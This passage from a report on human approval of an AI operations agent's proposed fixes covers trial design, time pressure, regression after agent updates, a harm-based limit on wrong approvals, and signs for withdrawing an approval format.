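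A realistic mix of right and wrong proposals would make the trial much longer. Collecting 224 wrong proposals per format takes 448 proposals if half are wrong, 1,120 if 20% are wrong and 11,200 if 2% are. Medical studies face the same problem, and *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* deliberately used equal numbers of malignant and non-malignant cases. A team could do the same to choose a format, then test the better one in a longer series with a smaller proportion of wrong proposals. Participants shouldn't know the proportion beforehand, as in good medical reader studies, which *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes.

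The trial may also lack the pressure of a real outage. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 decisions (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. But the experts relied on the AI more under time pressure (0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1), and when wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

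Wrong approvals could likewise be equal in number but differ in harm, so the team should also compare how much damage the approved changes would have done. The researchers acknowledge that a countdown is unlike real pressure, which comes from the number of cases waiting. An on-call engineer also faces pressure from worried colleagues and a service that is losing customers. In a conference talk, Google engineer Kieran Barry (2018) said that rehearsals can simulate the stress of an outage, and that trainers should adjust it to the trainee. A team could run part of the trial during such a rehearsal, with messages arriving while the engineer decides.

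Finally, the agent may change after the trial. Datadog found that improving one part of its agent could quietly make another part worse. Replaying the saved incidents through each new version would show whether it makes more mistakes, without taking up engineers' time. Only another trial with people would show whether its mistakes have become harder to recognise.

### When to withdraw a format

A team should set its limits before it starts using a format. It can calculate one limit from the harm that each kind of error does. Suppose 20% of proposals are wrong, engineers approve 85% of the right ones, and a wrong approval is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection. If engineers approve more than 34% of the wrong proposals, the approval step is worse than refusing everything. A team would probably choose a stricter limit.

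The team can't measure this rate promptly from live approvals alone, because it may not learn until much later that a proposal was wrong. It can run repeated small tests on saved incidents. The hospital project in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* held ten sessions over three months to check how often staff agreed with an AI, with a planned minimum of 18 chest X-rays per session. Rising agreement could mean that people had stopped checking or that the AI had improved, so an operations team should test with proposals already known to be right or wrong.

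These signs should lead the team to withdraw a format, at least until it has investigated:

- The wrong approval rate in repeated tests passes the limit, either overall or for one kind of mistake.
- Engineers approve proposals faster than they could have read the consequence line, and the agent hasn't become more accurate.
- A line that a program writes, such as the database limit, turns out to be false or out of date on a live proposal.
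- Several engineers approve a harmful change and later explain that they misunderstood the same part of the screen.
- A new version of the agent makes a kind of mistake that the trial didn't include, and engineers approve it.

If a program generates a false line in a proposal, the team is justified in withdrawing the format after that single case, even if nobody acted on the line, because the same fault could affect every proposal. The team can then go back to the previous format if it passed its test. Otherwise, engineers can use the agent's findings as leads and choose the fixes themselves. The team should add the proposal that exposed the problem to its saved incidents, so that the next format has to pass that test as well.
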